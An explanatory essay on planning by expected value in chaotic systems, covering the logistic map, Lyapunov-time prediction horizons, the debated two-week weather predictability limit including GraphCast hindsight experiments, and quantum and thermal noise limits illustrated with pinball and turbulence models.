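# Planning by expected value in a chaotic world with an imperfect model and limited computation

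## Expected values, world models and chaos

Planning by expected value is a way to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. The agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, lists the possible outcomes of each action and estimates each outcome's probability and value. It then picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This is harder in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, where tiny disturbances grow until they change the weather everywhere. How well the method works there depends on what the agent needs to know.

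An agent might want to know the exact outcome of an action, the probabilities of its possible outcomes, or only its expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), and o is worth V(o), the expected value of a is the sum of P(o | a) × V(o) over all outcomes. An agent can calculate the expected value from the probabilities and payoffs, but very different sets of probabilities can give the same expected value, so an agent can have it right and still know very little about what will happen.

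Choosing by expected value requires only the average value of each option, and often only the ranking of those averages. If one road to the airport takes around forty minutes and the other around an hour, a driver can choose the faster one without knowing whether it averages thirty-eight minutes or forty-three.

Philosophers and economists usually measure payoffs in utility, a number representing how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end. It also lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities the agent cannot state precisely, and aversion to risk.

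An agent gets its probabilities from a world model, a rule for how the current state and the agent's action lead to the next state. A state is a full description of the system at one moment. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the standard mathematical form of such a model, without the agent's action. This form consists of a set of possible states, a rule that carries each state forward in time, and a measure of the size of each region of states. To predict, the agent starts from an initial state and applies the rule repeatedly.

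### A rule that defeats exact prediction

One case of the logistic map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, 0.0879, and it never settles down. Davies and Xiao (2024), in *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence*, explain its use as a simple population model, where x is the population as a fraction of the maximum its resources can support. Growth raises x and crowding lowers it. The rule involves no chance, so the same start always gives the same sequence.

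A second copy started from 0.3000000001 differs from the first by one part in ten billion. The gap roughly doubles at each step. It is about one part in ten million after ten steps, one in ten thousand after twenty, and a tenth of the whole range after thirty. At around step 33 it fills the range, and from then on one copy can't be used to predict the other. The doubling follows from an exact formula for the map, which Davies and Xiao quote: after n steps, x equals sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the start. Each step doubles the angle inside the sine, along with any error in that angle.

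Chaos is behaviour in which small differences between initial states grow exponentially, even when the rules are deterministic. Over a time t, a small gap grows by a factor of about e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth (notation from *Chaos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives λ = ln 2 for this map from almost every starting point, so its Lyapunov time is about 1.4 steps.

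A system can make small differences grow exponentially without being chaotic. The encyclopedia's example is the rule that multiplies x by 1.1 at every step. Under that rule, x keeps getting larger and never returns to values it has passed. The logistic map keeps x between 0 and 1, so it must fold that range back on itself as fast as it stretches it.

### The ticket

Suppose a ticket on this system costs 0.30 and pays 1 if x is above 0.75 at step 60. The agent has the exact rule and knows the start to ten decimal places. That precision is lost by around step 33, so the agent can't predict the value of x at step 60.

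The ticket is still worth buying. The map's long-run distribution gives the fraction of time the system spends in each region of its states, and x is above 0.75 for one third of the time. Simulations in *Distinguishability notion based on Wootters statistical distance* (2016) produced the same distribution from different starting points. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the ticket has an expected payoff of 0.333. Its price is 0.30, so the expected gain is 0.033.

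Davies and Xiao justify applying a long-run figure to one particular step. They assume that the agent's uncertainty about the start is a reasonably smooth spread of possible values, and prove that the distribution after n steps differs from the long-run one by at most a constant divided by 2ⁿ. The probability becomes reliable because each step stretches the initial spread, which is also why an exact forecast fails. The constant is large when the agent knows the start precisely, since a narrow spread takes longer to cover the range, but 2⁶⁰ is much larger. For a start known to one part in ten billion, their bound puts the chance of a win at step 60 within one ten-millionth of 1/3.

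Two times in three, someone who buys a ticket ends up 0.30 poorer. An agent who considered only the most likely outcome would predict "no win" and be right twice as often as wrong, but would therefore turn down a good ticket.

An agent can also go wrong by averaging over the wrong probabilities. Someone who assumed that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 would put the chance of a win at 1/4 and decline, which is the correct choice given that belief. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) calls an action "Bayes optimal" if it has the lowest expected loss under the agent's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

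### Laplace's demon and what other agents lack

Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that could comprehend, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it. Nothing about the future would be uncertain to this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon. Frigg and colleagues distinguish three of its abilities: it can determine the true initial state, knows the true laws, and can calculate arbitrarily fast. For the demon to be certain of the future, the world must also be deterministic.

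The demon would know whether the ticket wins. Any other agent falls short in at least one of these respects, and each shortfall spoils the forecast differently:

- Without the exact initial state, the agent has an error that doubles sixty times before the ticket pays out. Ten decimal places are far too few, and about twenty would do.
- Without the exact laws, the agent adds a new error at every step, even from a perfect start. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, one of them with a slightly wrong model, to study what follows from this.
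- Without enough computation, the agent has to round. The number of decimal digits in x doubles at each step (0.3, 0.84, 0.5376, 0.99434496), so that writing out x exactly at step 60 would take more than a quintillion digits. A computer working to the usual sixteen digits or so has lost the true sequence by about step 53. Carrying thirty digits cures this for a single number, but a model of the atmosphere has a great many numbers to carry, and the cost of each step is already high.
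- In a world with chance, a small random nudge at every step would be enough to defeat the demon itself. Frigg and colleagues remark that it would then make perfect probability forecasts. It would lose the exact outcomes and keep every expected value.

Only the last of these concerns whether the world is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the confusion about chaos and determinism to treating "deterministic" and "predictable" as the same thing. The logistic map is deterministic, but anyone who has to measure its starting value can't predict it beyond a few dozen steps.

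### Uncertainty that knowledge would remove

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. The distinction matters in practice because a planner can reduce epistemic uncertainty with better measurements but can only average over aleatoric uncertainty.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on context. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude that the two are not "absolute notions", since a change of context can turn one into the other. *Uncertainty in Physics and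 AI* (2026) observes that, in physics, a model that tracks more variables can sometimes explain what a coarser model treats as noise.

The observations an agent can make also matter, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Somebody tosses a fair coin and hides the result. An observer can collect data at one site, where every reading is a new coin flip unrelated to the hidden one, but has to predict the reading at a second site, which reports the hidden coin. A million readings from the first site leave the observer at fifty-fifty, while a single reading from the second reveals the result. The observer's uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, yet more data from the first site will never reduce it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from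 a different source would remove.

What an agent can predict also depends on its computing power. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string exactly, but an observer with limited computing time and no seed cannot tell a strong generator's output from true randomness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that how random something appears depends on the observer's resources, and they extend the argument to chaotic systems. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, cannot predict the state of such a system far ahead, but it can still learn the long-run distribution of states.

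Whether the uncertainty about the ticket is epistemic therefore depends on the instruments available to the agent. It is epistemic if the agent could buy a better instrument and measure the initial condition to twenty decimal places. If the best instrument in existence measures only ten, the uncertainty is, for practical purposes, like that of a dice roll. The ticket's expected value is 0.333 in both cases.

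### Does unpredictability put a low ceiling on planning?

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much chaos limits planning. Some argue that the limit is severe, because much of what agents care about depends on systems that are or may be chaotic, where even an enormous improvement in measurement extends forecasts only slightly. A much more intelligent planner would then do hardly better than an ordinary one, an argument also made in disputes about the limits of intelligence. Others argue that planners seldom need to predict exact outcomes, and that the averages they do need can be estimated much further ahead.

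The ticket allows a rough comparison between the demon and the agent with ten decimal places. The demon buys only winning tickets, so it makes 0.70 one time in three, an average of 0.233 per ticket offered. The agent buys every ticket and makes an average of 0.033. It can't recover the difference of 0.20 through better calculation from those ten decimal places. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the loss that an agent expects even from its best available action. If the loss is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, the agent's uncertainty about this ticket is 0.20.

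At the original ticket price, the agent can gain at most one seventh as much as the demon, but a lower price raises that fraction. If the ticket costs 0.05, the demon averages 0.317 and the agent 0.283, about nine tenths as much, even though the system is just as chaotic and the agent knows no more about it. How much unpredictability reduces a planner's gain therefore depends on the decision, and a general claim about how much chaos hurts planning will be wrong for many particular choices.

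In other ways, the ticket is a special case. The agent has an advantage that few real planners have, because it knows the exact law and the long-run distribution never changes. It is also more restricted, because a buyer must commit at the start and cannot influence x afterwards. If the seller allowed a second reading at step 40, again to ten decimal places, the error would grow to only about one part in ten thousand by step 60, and the agent could pick out the winning tickets almost as well as the demon.

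## Finding how far ahead an exact outcome can be predicted

In the logistic map, an error of one part in ten billion grows to fill the whole range after about 33 steps. For any system whose rate of error growth is known, a similar calculation gives the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of the exact outcome is no better than a guess from long-run frequencies.

An initial error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the agent can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the formula that Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, use for the predictability time:

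T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

For the logistic map, 1/λ is 1.44 steps, the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ and the range is 1 wide. The natural logarithm of the range divided by the initial error is 23.0, so T is about 33 steps.

The horizon depends on measurement accuracy only through the logarithm, so measuring ten times more finely adds ln(10)/λ, or 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the measurement already was. In the logistic map, that is 3.3 steps per decimal place, so twenty decimal places give 66 steps and forty give 133. Tolerating a tenfold larger error also adds 3.3 steps, provided the larger error is still well below the full range. Halving the growth rate λ helps much more, because it doubles the horizon at every level of accuracy.

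Initial error comes from the simulation as well as from measurement. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) lists the simulation algorithm and the accuracy of the arithmetic among the things that set the horizon. It also lists the initial state, because λ is an average and errors grow faster from some states than from others.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) concludes that machines with vastly more computing power than people might be only marginally better at predicting and planning, because more accurate measurements extend forecasts so little. The paper simulates an object whose position x becomes x² − 1.9 every second. If an observer measures the starting position to within one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast lasts about 49 seconds before it is off by more than half. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. Measuring down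 to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance, makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as the original. In a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, the same improvement in accuracy makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long.

The simulations support the part about predicting but don't settle the part about planning, because a planner, like the buyer of the logistic-map ticket, may not need to predict an exact position.

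### When small errors grow faster than large ones

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some systems have a limit on prediction that extra decimal places can't extend, whereas the formula allows any horizon with enough of them. In the abstract that Valadão and colleagues quote, he proposed that certain deterministic fluids with many scales of motion are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Within a fixed time, two nearly identical states of such a fluid come to differ as much as two states picked at random, and a smaller initial error cannot lengthen that time.

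Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and the argument depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones. An error in the small eddies soon ruins the forecast of those eddies, then disturbs the slightly larger ones around them, and so on up to the storm systems. Valadão and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation, due to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly, in which an error takes about one turnover of an eddy to spread to the next larger size. In turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in 0.63 of the time. The total delay, in turnovers of the largest eddies, is therefore 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds about 2.7 however many terms are added.

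Suppose the largest eddies take five days to turn over. The table compares this fluid with a simple chaotic system in which each step up in an error's size takes the same five days.

| Size of the eddies that contain the initial error | Horizon if every step takes five days | Horizon if smaller eddies are faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the largest | 10 days | 8.1 days |
| 1/8 | 20 days | 11.4 days |
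| 1/64 | 35 days | 13.0 days |
| 1/1,024 | 55 days | 13.4 days |
| Infinitely small | No limit | 13.5 days |

An observer who maps eddies 1/1,024 the size of the largest, instead of 1/64, can predict twenty days further ahead in the simple system and about eleven hours further in the fluid.

Real air has a smallest eddy, because friction smooths out anything finer. For errors below that size the simple formula holds again, so better measurement could in principle still extend the horizon. Valadão and colleagues show why this is no use in practice. The growth rate of tiny errors depends on the fastest eddies. For a wind of ten metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, that rate is about 30,000 per turnover of the kilometre-wide eddies, which takes around a hundred seconds. To forecast one turnover further, an observer would have to shrink the initial error by a factor with more than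 13,000 digits. Thermal motion would swamp the error long before it was that small.

They found both kinds of growth in a simplified model of turbulence with one variable for each scale. Tiny errors grew at a constant exponential rate. The growth rate of larger errors was inversely proportional to the square of their size and did not depend on the fluid's viscosity.

Whether a fluid has a finite prediction horizon depends on how quickly the energy of its motion falls off towards smaller scales, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) explain in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* If energy falls more slowly than the third power of the scale, small errors grow faster than large ones and the horizon is finite. If it falls more steeply, predictability might be unlimited. The paper cites growing evidence that errors at scales between single clouds and whole storm systems behave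 as in the finite case.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists widely accept Lorenz's theory but not his model. The main reason reported is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Estimating how far ahead real weather can be predicted therefore requires other evidence.

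### Estimates for the weather

The best-known limit on weather prediction is two weeks. People often credit this figure to Lorenz, but Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group used an early model of the global atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days, and extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

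Most estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted come from running a model at least twice from similar states and treating one run as the truth (Lorenz, 1982). Warren Washington did this at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), and recalled in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that the error levelled off after three to four weeks.

The two-week figure was sensitive to how quickly errors double. An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks, while one that doubles every three days grows that much in less than nine days. Lorenz (1975) noted that the first ideas about this growth rate came from very crude models, although these represented fairly well the process that seems to matter most, the wind's transport of the air's properties.

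Forecasters now measure skill by comparing forecast and observed maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. These maps show the large highs and lows that steer the weather. The score is the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from normal, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its score stays above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that the best forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, stayed useful for about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier.

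One study tested how much further ahead weather could be forecast by running the European Centre's model from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. Each date had two ensembles, which are sets of simulations started from slightly different states. The initial differences were as large as the errors in current weather analyses in one ensemble and a tenth as large in the other. Reducing the initial error tenfold extended useful forecasts by up to five days, to about fifteen.

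Fifteen days after one of the December starts, even the tiny differences had produced entirely different weather. Northern Europe actually had a severe cold spell, but one simulation from the more accurate set showed temperatures there slightly above normal and extreme cold across most of the United States. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that midlatitude weather has an intrinsic predictability limit of about two weeks, which would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned their methods and experiments. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) defends the estimate of at most five extra days.

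A five-day gain from a tenfold cut in initial error doesn't by itself prove that there is a fixed limit. In the simple formula, that gain corresponds to a doubling time of 1.5 days, and every further tenfold cut would add another five days. In Lorenz's theory, later cuts would add less and less. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that the first kind of error growth gives way to the second at around a tenth of today's initial error. Above that level, most of the damage to a forecast comes from errors already present in the large-scale weather, while below it most comes from errors that start in clouds and spread to larger scales.

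Selz and Craig describe how errors spread from clouds in three stages. Tiny errors first scramble the pattern of clouds within six to twelve hours, where warm air is rising and water vapour is condensing. Waves then carry the disturbance outwards while it adjusts to the larger flow. Finally, it grows through the storm systems and reaches planetary scale after about two weeks. The initial errors in today's forecasts are so large that their growth begins at the last stage. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that large-scale errors dominated the ensembles for two winter storms.

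Better observations are therefore still worthwhile, up to a point. Improving them by about another factor of ten should give nearly the full gain that the simple formula predicts. In slides on the same question, Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts of midlatitude pressure, temperature and wind have one more week of improvement left.

The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. Kieu (2024) notes in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the two-week figure applies to pressure maps, while the intensity of a tropical cyclone is predictable for only one to three days after its peak, and small-scale rainfall for one or two. In experiments reviewed by Vonich and Hakim, models detailed enough to represent storm clouds put the limit at 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

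The average of an ensemble has skill for even longer, up to about 23 days. This is consistent with a two-week limit for single forecasts, because averaging removes the details that differ between simulations and keeps what they share. The average is therefore smoother than the actual weather on any one day.

### Skill beyond thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim's own experiment challenges the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google trained on ERA5, a record of past weather. ERA5 combines observations with a weather model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. GraphCast takes two of these states, six hours apart, and predicts the next one, six hours later. Feeding its output back in extends the forecast. The version they used has a grid of one degree, about 100 kilometres, so the results apply only to large weather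 systems.

They looked for initial states that would have led to better forecasts:

1. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a chosen date and compared the forecast with the weather that followed.
2. They calculated how each number in the initial state affected the total error, by working backwards through every step of the network.
3. They adjusted the initial state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this up to a hundred times.
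4. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time, starting each round from the state they had already corrected.

They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data. After ten days, the squared error of the corrected forecasts was on average 86% lower than that of forecasts from the original ERA5 states. The reductions ranged from 77% to 91%.

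These runs corrected the forecasts over 14 days, because 32-bit arithmetic could not represent the finer adjustments that longer periods needed. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit arithmetic and extended the period to 32 days, the longest their computer memory allowed. The corrected forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until day 27.5 and were measurably better than the uncorrected ones until day 33.

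The corrections were about as large as the typical errors in weather analyses. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding only the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

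Vonich and Hakim could find those adjustments only because they already had the weather they were predicting, so their method can't produce a forecast in advance. The experiment shows that initial states exist from which GraphCast follows the real weather for a month, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could identify those states in real time.

The logistic map shows why hindsight makes such a result hard to interpret. By step 60, the starting values that agree with a ten-digit measurement have spread over the whole range many times, so some of them lead to each value of x in that range. Someone who already knows x at step 60 can find a start that "predicts" it, but finding one is not evidence of how far ahead anyone can forecast.

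Vonich and Hakim looked for a single initial state from which the model would reproduce the global weather every six hours for up to 32 days. That state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the sequence it had to match, so a model with badly wrong large-scale behaviour would probably have no initial state that worked. They also checked that the corrected forecasts had not improved just by becoming smoother, and they found similar gains in twelve cases based on a different weather record.

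The corrections may instead exploit quirks of the network, much as changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely, because the average corrections form physically sensible patterns and running the search ten times longer brought almost no further gain. They also tested the corrected states in Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. The corrections helped most at four days, when they reduced its error by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point, but they made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse.

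The difference was partly technical, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two corrected input states and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, Vonich and Hakim conclude that the corrections both repair errors in the initial state and compensate for GraphCast's faults. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had suggested that model error mattered little, since the two models improved by similar amounts at ten days, but the larger sample overturned that finding.

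### What the result implies for the limit

Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time after which no adjustment to the initial state reduces the forecast's error. The usual definition is the time by which two almost identical states have become as different as two random ones. These definitions can give different limits for the same system, so Vonich and Hakim's figure of 33 days does not simply replace the earlier figure of 14 days.

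They nevertheless argue that the result counts against the older figure of two weeks. If small-scale errors destroyed all large-scale predictability within that time, no initial state should give a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere beyond it. They suggest that errors in clouds and gusts may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

That inference is weaker because the forecasts were made with knowledge of the outcome. A search that uses the outcome could also adjust the initial state to compensate for later effects of clouds and storms that GraphCast doesn't represent. Errors may also grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the fast spread of tiny errors in a physically consistent way.

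Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation, based partly on a small artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Another network, trained on all the variables at every time step, forecast much worse, although its errors grew at nearly the true rate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI weather models similarly learn the average effect of small-scale motion without its rapid error growth. If so, the 33 days may partly measure how predictable GraphCast's smoother version of the atmosphere is. They don't treat the old limit as settled either, and think these models' success is a reason to revisit the theory behind it.

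*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reconciles the two figures by arguing that the two-week limit holds for the full state of the atmosphere, while slowly changing patterns such as planetary waves stay predictable for longer. On this view, the same search should succeed with other AI models, but so far the evidence comes only from GraphCast. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, and says that the extra predictability can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the initial conditions.

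Even if the atmosphere allows month-long forecasts, measuring it well enough would be extremely difficult. GraphCast is itself chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim added small random errors to its initial states, the errors doubled about once a day from the third day onwards. At that rate, the horizon formula implies that extending useful forecasts from 10 days to 27.5 would require an initial state nearly 200,000 times more accurate. A convincing test would find such states using only the observations available when the forecast begins, and then run them in a physics-based model that includes the rapid growth of small errors.

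## Working out the limit set by quantum and thermal noise

In a simple chaotic system, an agent could predict as far ahead as it liked if it could keep shrinking the initial error. Two physical limits prevent this. The first is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The spread in an object's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum (its mass times its velocity) is at least ħ/2, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A better instrument doesn't help, because no object has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time.

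The second is heat, which keeps the molecules of every object and the surrounding air in constant random motion. An agent could cool a small object or track some of this motion, but it can't track every molecule in a room.

Quantum and thermal noise are both tiny for anything large enough to see. How soon they spoil a forecast depends on how fast the system amplifies them, and collisions between round objects amplify them very quickly.

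### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated the amplification for a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball keeps its speed when it bounces.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge at different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for this machine.

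Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After eight bounces the error is only 0.04 mm, but after twelve it is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

He concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path among the disks for more than 12 bounces, and that chaos therefore limits how skilled a player can be. Readers of the post objected to the second conclusion because skilled players mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board.

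The figure of 12 also depends on the starting error. Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit set by the uncertainty principle, but the principle allows a heavy object to have a much more precise position. If the position of an 80-gram pinball is uncertain by one atom's width, the principle requires its velocity to be uncertain by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, which makes no noticeable difference over twelve bounces.

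### The smallest possible starting error

The physicists Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the quantum limit for colliding balls. They start with two balls whose sideways positions each have a spread a. Making a smaller increases the spread in sideways momentum, so the balls drift further off course before they meet. The uncertainty in how far off-centre they collide is

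Δb = √2 × (a + ħl / 2amv)

where l is the average distance between collisions, m is a ball's mass and v is its speed. The first term grows with a and the second shrinks, so there is a best compromise, at a = √(ħl/2mv). The uncertainty is then 2√(ħl/mv), and no preparation of the balls can make it smaller.

Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r, where r is a ball's radius. Albrecht and Phillips count the collisions until the uncertainty equals r, when it is no longer certain which balls will collide next. The growth factors in this table follow from their values for l and r.

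| System | Smallest uncertainty (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions until it equals the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70 times | 8 |
| Water molecules | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 times | Less than 1 |
| Air molecules | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | About 4,250 times | Less than 1 |

Billiard balls become unpredictable sooner than bumper cars mainly because they travel much further between collisions, relative to their size. In air, the uncertainty is 18 times a molecule's radius before the first collision, so molecules can't be treated as small balls on definite paths, even at the start. In *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, Wallace (2021) used essentially the same formula and found that a typical gas molecule spreads to tens of times its own width between collisions.

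The smallest uncertainty for a billiard ball is about two million times smaller than an atom. If Heninger's calculation starts from that value, with the same fivefold growth per bounce, the error takes 21 bounces rather than 12 to reach 2.4 cm. Using a pinball's mass, a speed of one metre per second and the 5 cm gap adds one bounce, and using Albrecht and Phillips's slightly larger growth factor removes two or three.

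The quantum limit for this machine is therefore about 20 bounces. Heninger's figure of 12 is the number someone could predict with atomic precision, and a more precise agent could in principle predict more. His broader point about prediction still holds, because improving precision two-million-fold adds only nine bounces.

Heat probably sets a tighter limit on a real machine. An 80-gram ball in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings at room temperature has a random velocity of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. In the twentieth of a second between disks, this could move the ball a tenth of an atom's width, and an error of that size grows larger than the disks by about the fourteenth bounce. An agent would have to cool the machine or measure this motion to get closer to the quantum limit.

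Quantum uncertainty can also grow enough to affect very large objects. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about 42 days. In *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, Wojciech Zurek estimates the moon's action, a measure of the scale of its motion, at 10⁷⁷ ħ. The natural logarithm of 10⁷⁷ is 177, so quantum uncertainty would cover every orientation after 177 Lyapunov times, or about 20 years.

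### Thermal noise in turbulent air

Molecular motion constantly disturbs the smallest eddies in turbulent air, where the errors Lorenz described begin spreading to larger eddies. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) investigated how long this disturbance takes to reach the largest eddies.

They couldn't simulate the full equations of fluid motion, because the Reynolds number, which measures how turbulent a flow is, exceeds 200 million in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, while simulations that include thermal noise reach about 500. They used the Sabra model instead, which has one variable for each size of eddy, with each size half the one above. They added a weak random term for molecular motion and ran the model many times from exactly the same state, so that the runs differed only in their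 molecular noise.

For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time until the runs had come to differ substantially was

t = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the size of the eddy and ε is the rate at which the turbulence turns its energy into heat, per kilogram of air. With their value for the lower atmosphere, 0.04 watts per kilogram, the formula gives ten seconds for eddies a metre across and 17 minutes for eddies a kilometre across. The largest eddies turn over in about five minutes, and Bandak and colleagues conclude that molecular motion affects them within a single turnover.

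With the noise switched off, every run gave the same result. The differences between noisy runs grew from the smallest eddies upwards. The noise's direct effect on the large eddies examined was at least 10,000 times smaller than the differences found there. Valadão and colleagues compared runs of a noisy Sabra model that started from identical states, and found that adding an initial error smaller than the thermal motion made no difference, so measuring the initial state more finely than that would not help.

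Bandak and colleagues also found that the probabilities of different eddy speeds approached fixed values as the Reynolds number rose, and were the same for two kinds of noise. A forecaster could therefore know these probabilities without knowing the details of the molecular motion. In ordinary chaos, such universal probabilities appear only after a very long time, but here they appeared within a few turnovers.

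The main weakness of this evidence is that the Sabra model leaves out the shapes and positions of eddies, and Bandak and colleagues say that their result still needs confirmation beyond that model. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev, 2025) uses a model closer to real fluids. It keeps the form of the full three-dimensional equations but includes only a sparse set of wavelengths. The flow again stayed random as the noise shrank towards zero.

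The exact timing is less certain. In the model chain of *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026), noise reached the large scales after only about 0.3 turnovers. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) reports indirect experimental support for the theory, but nobody has observed the immediate effects in a laboratory flow. The largest eddies in these estimates are only a kilometre across, and a disturbance would take much longer to reach a storm system.

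### Are all practical probabilities quantum?

Albrecht and Phillips go further and argue that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. On their view, giving a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads works because quantum events inside the tosser's body randomise the result, though people who use that figure may think they are describing their own ignorance.

They trace the uncertainty in a coin toss to nerve signals, whose timing varies by about a millisecond. Earlier research attributed this variation to random changes in the number of open ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a nerve cell. Molecules jostling in water cause those changes, and the table above suggests that the motion of water molecules is thoroughly quantum. For a coin 1 cm across, with the hand moving at 5 metres per second and the flip adding another 5, the timing error changes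 the total rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to decide between heads and tails.

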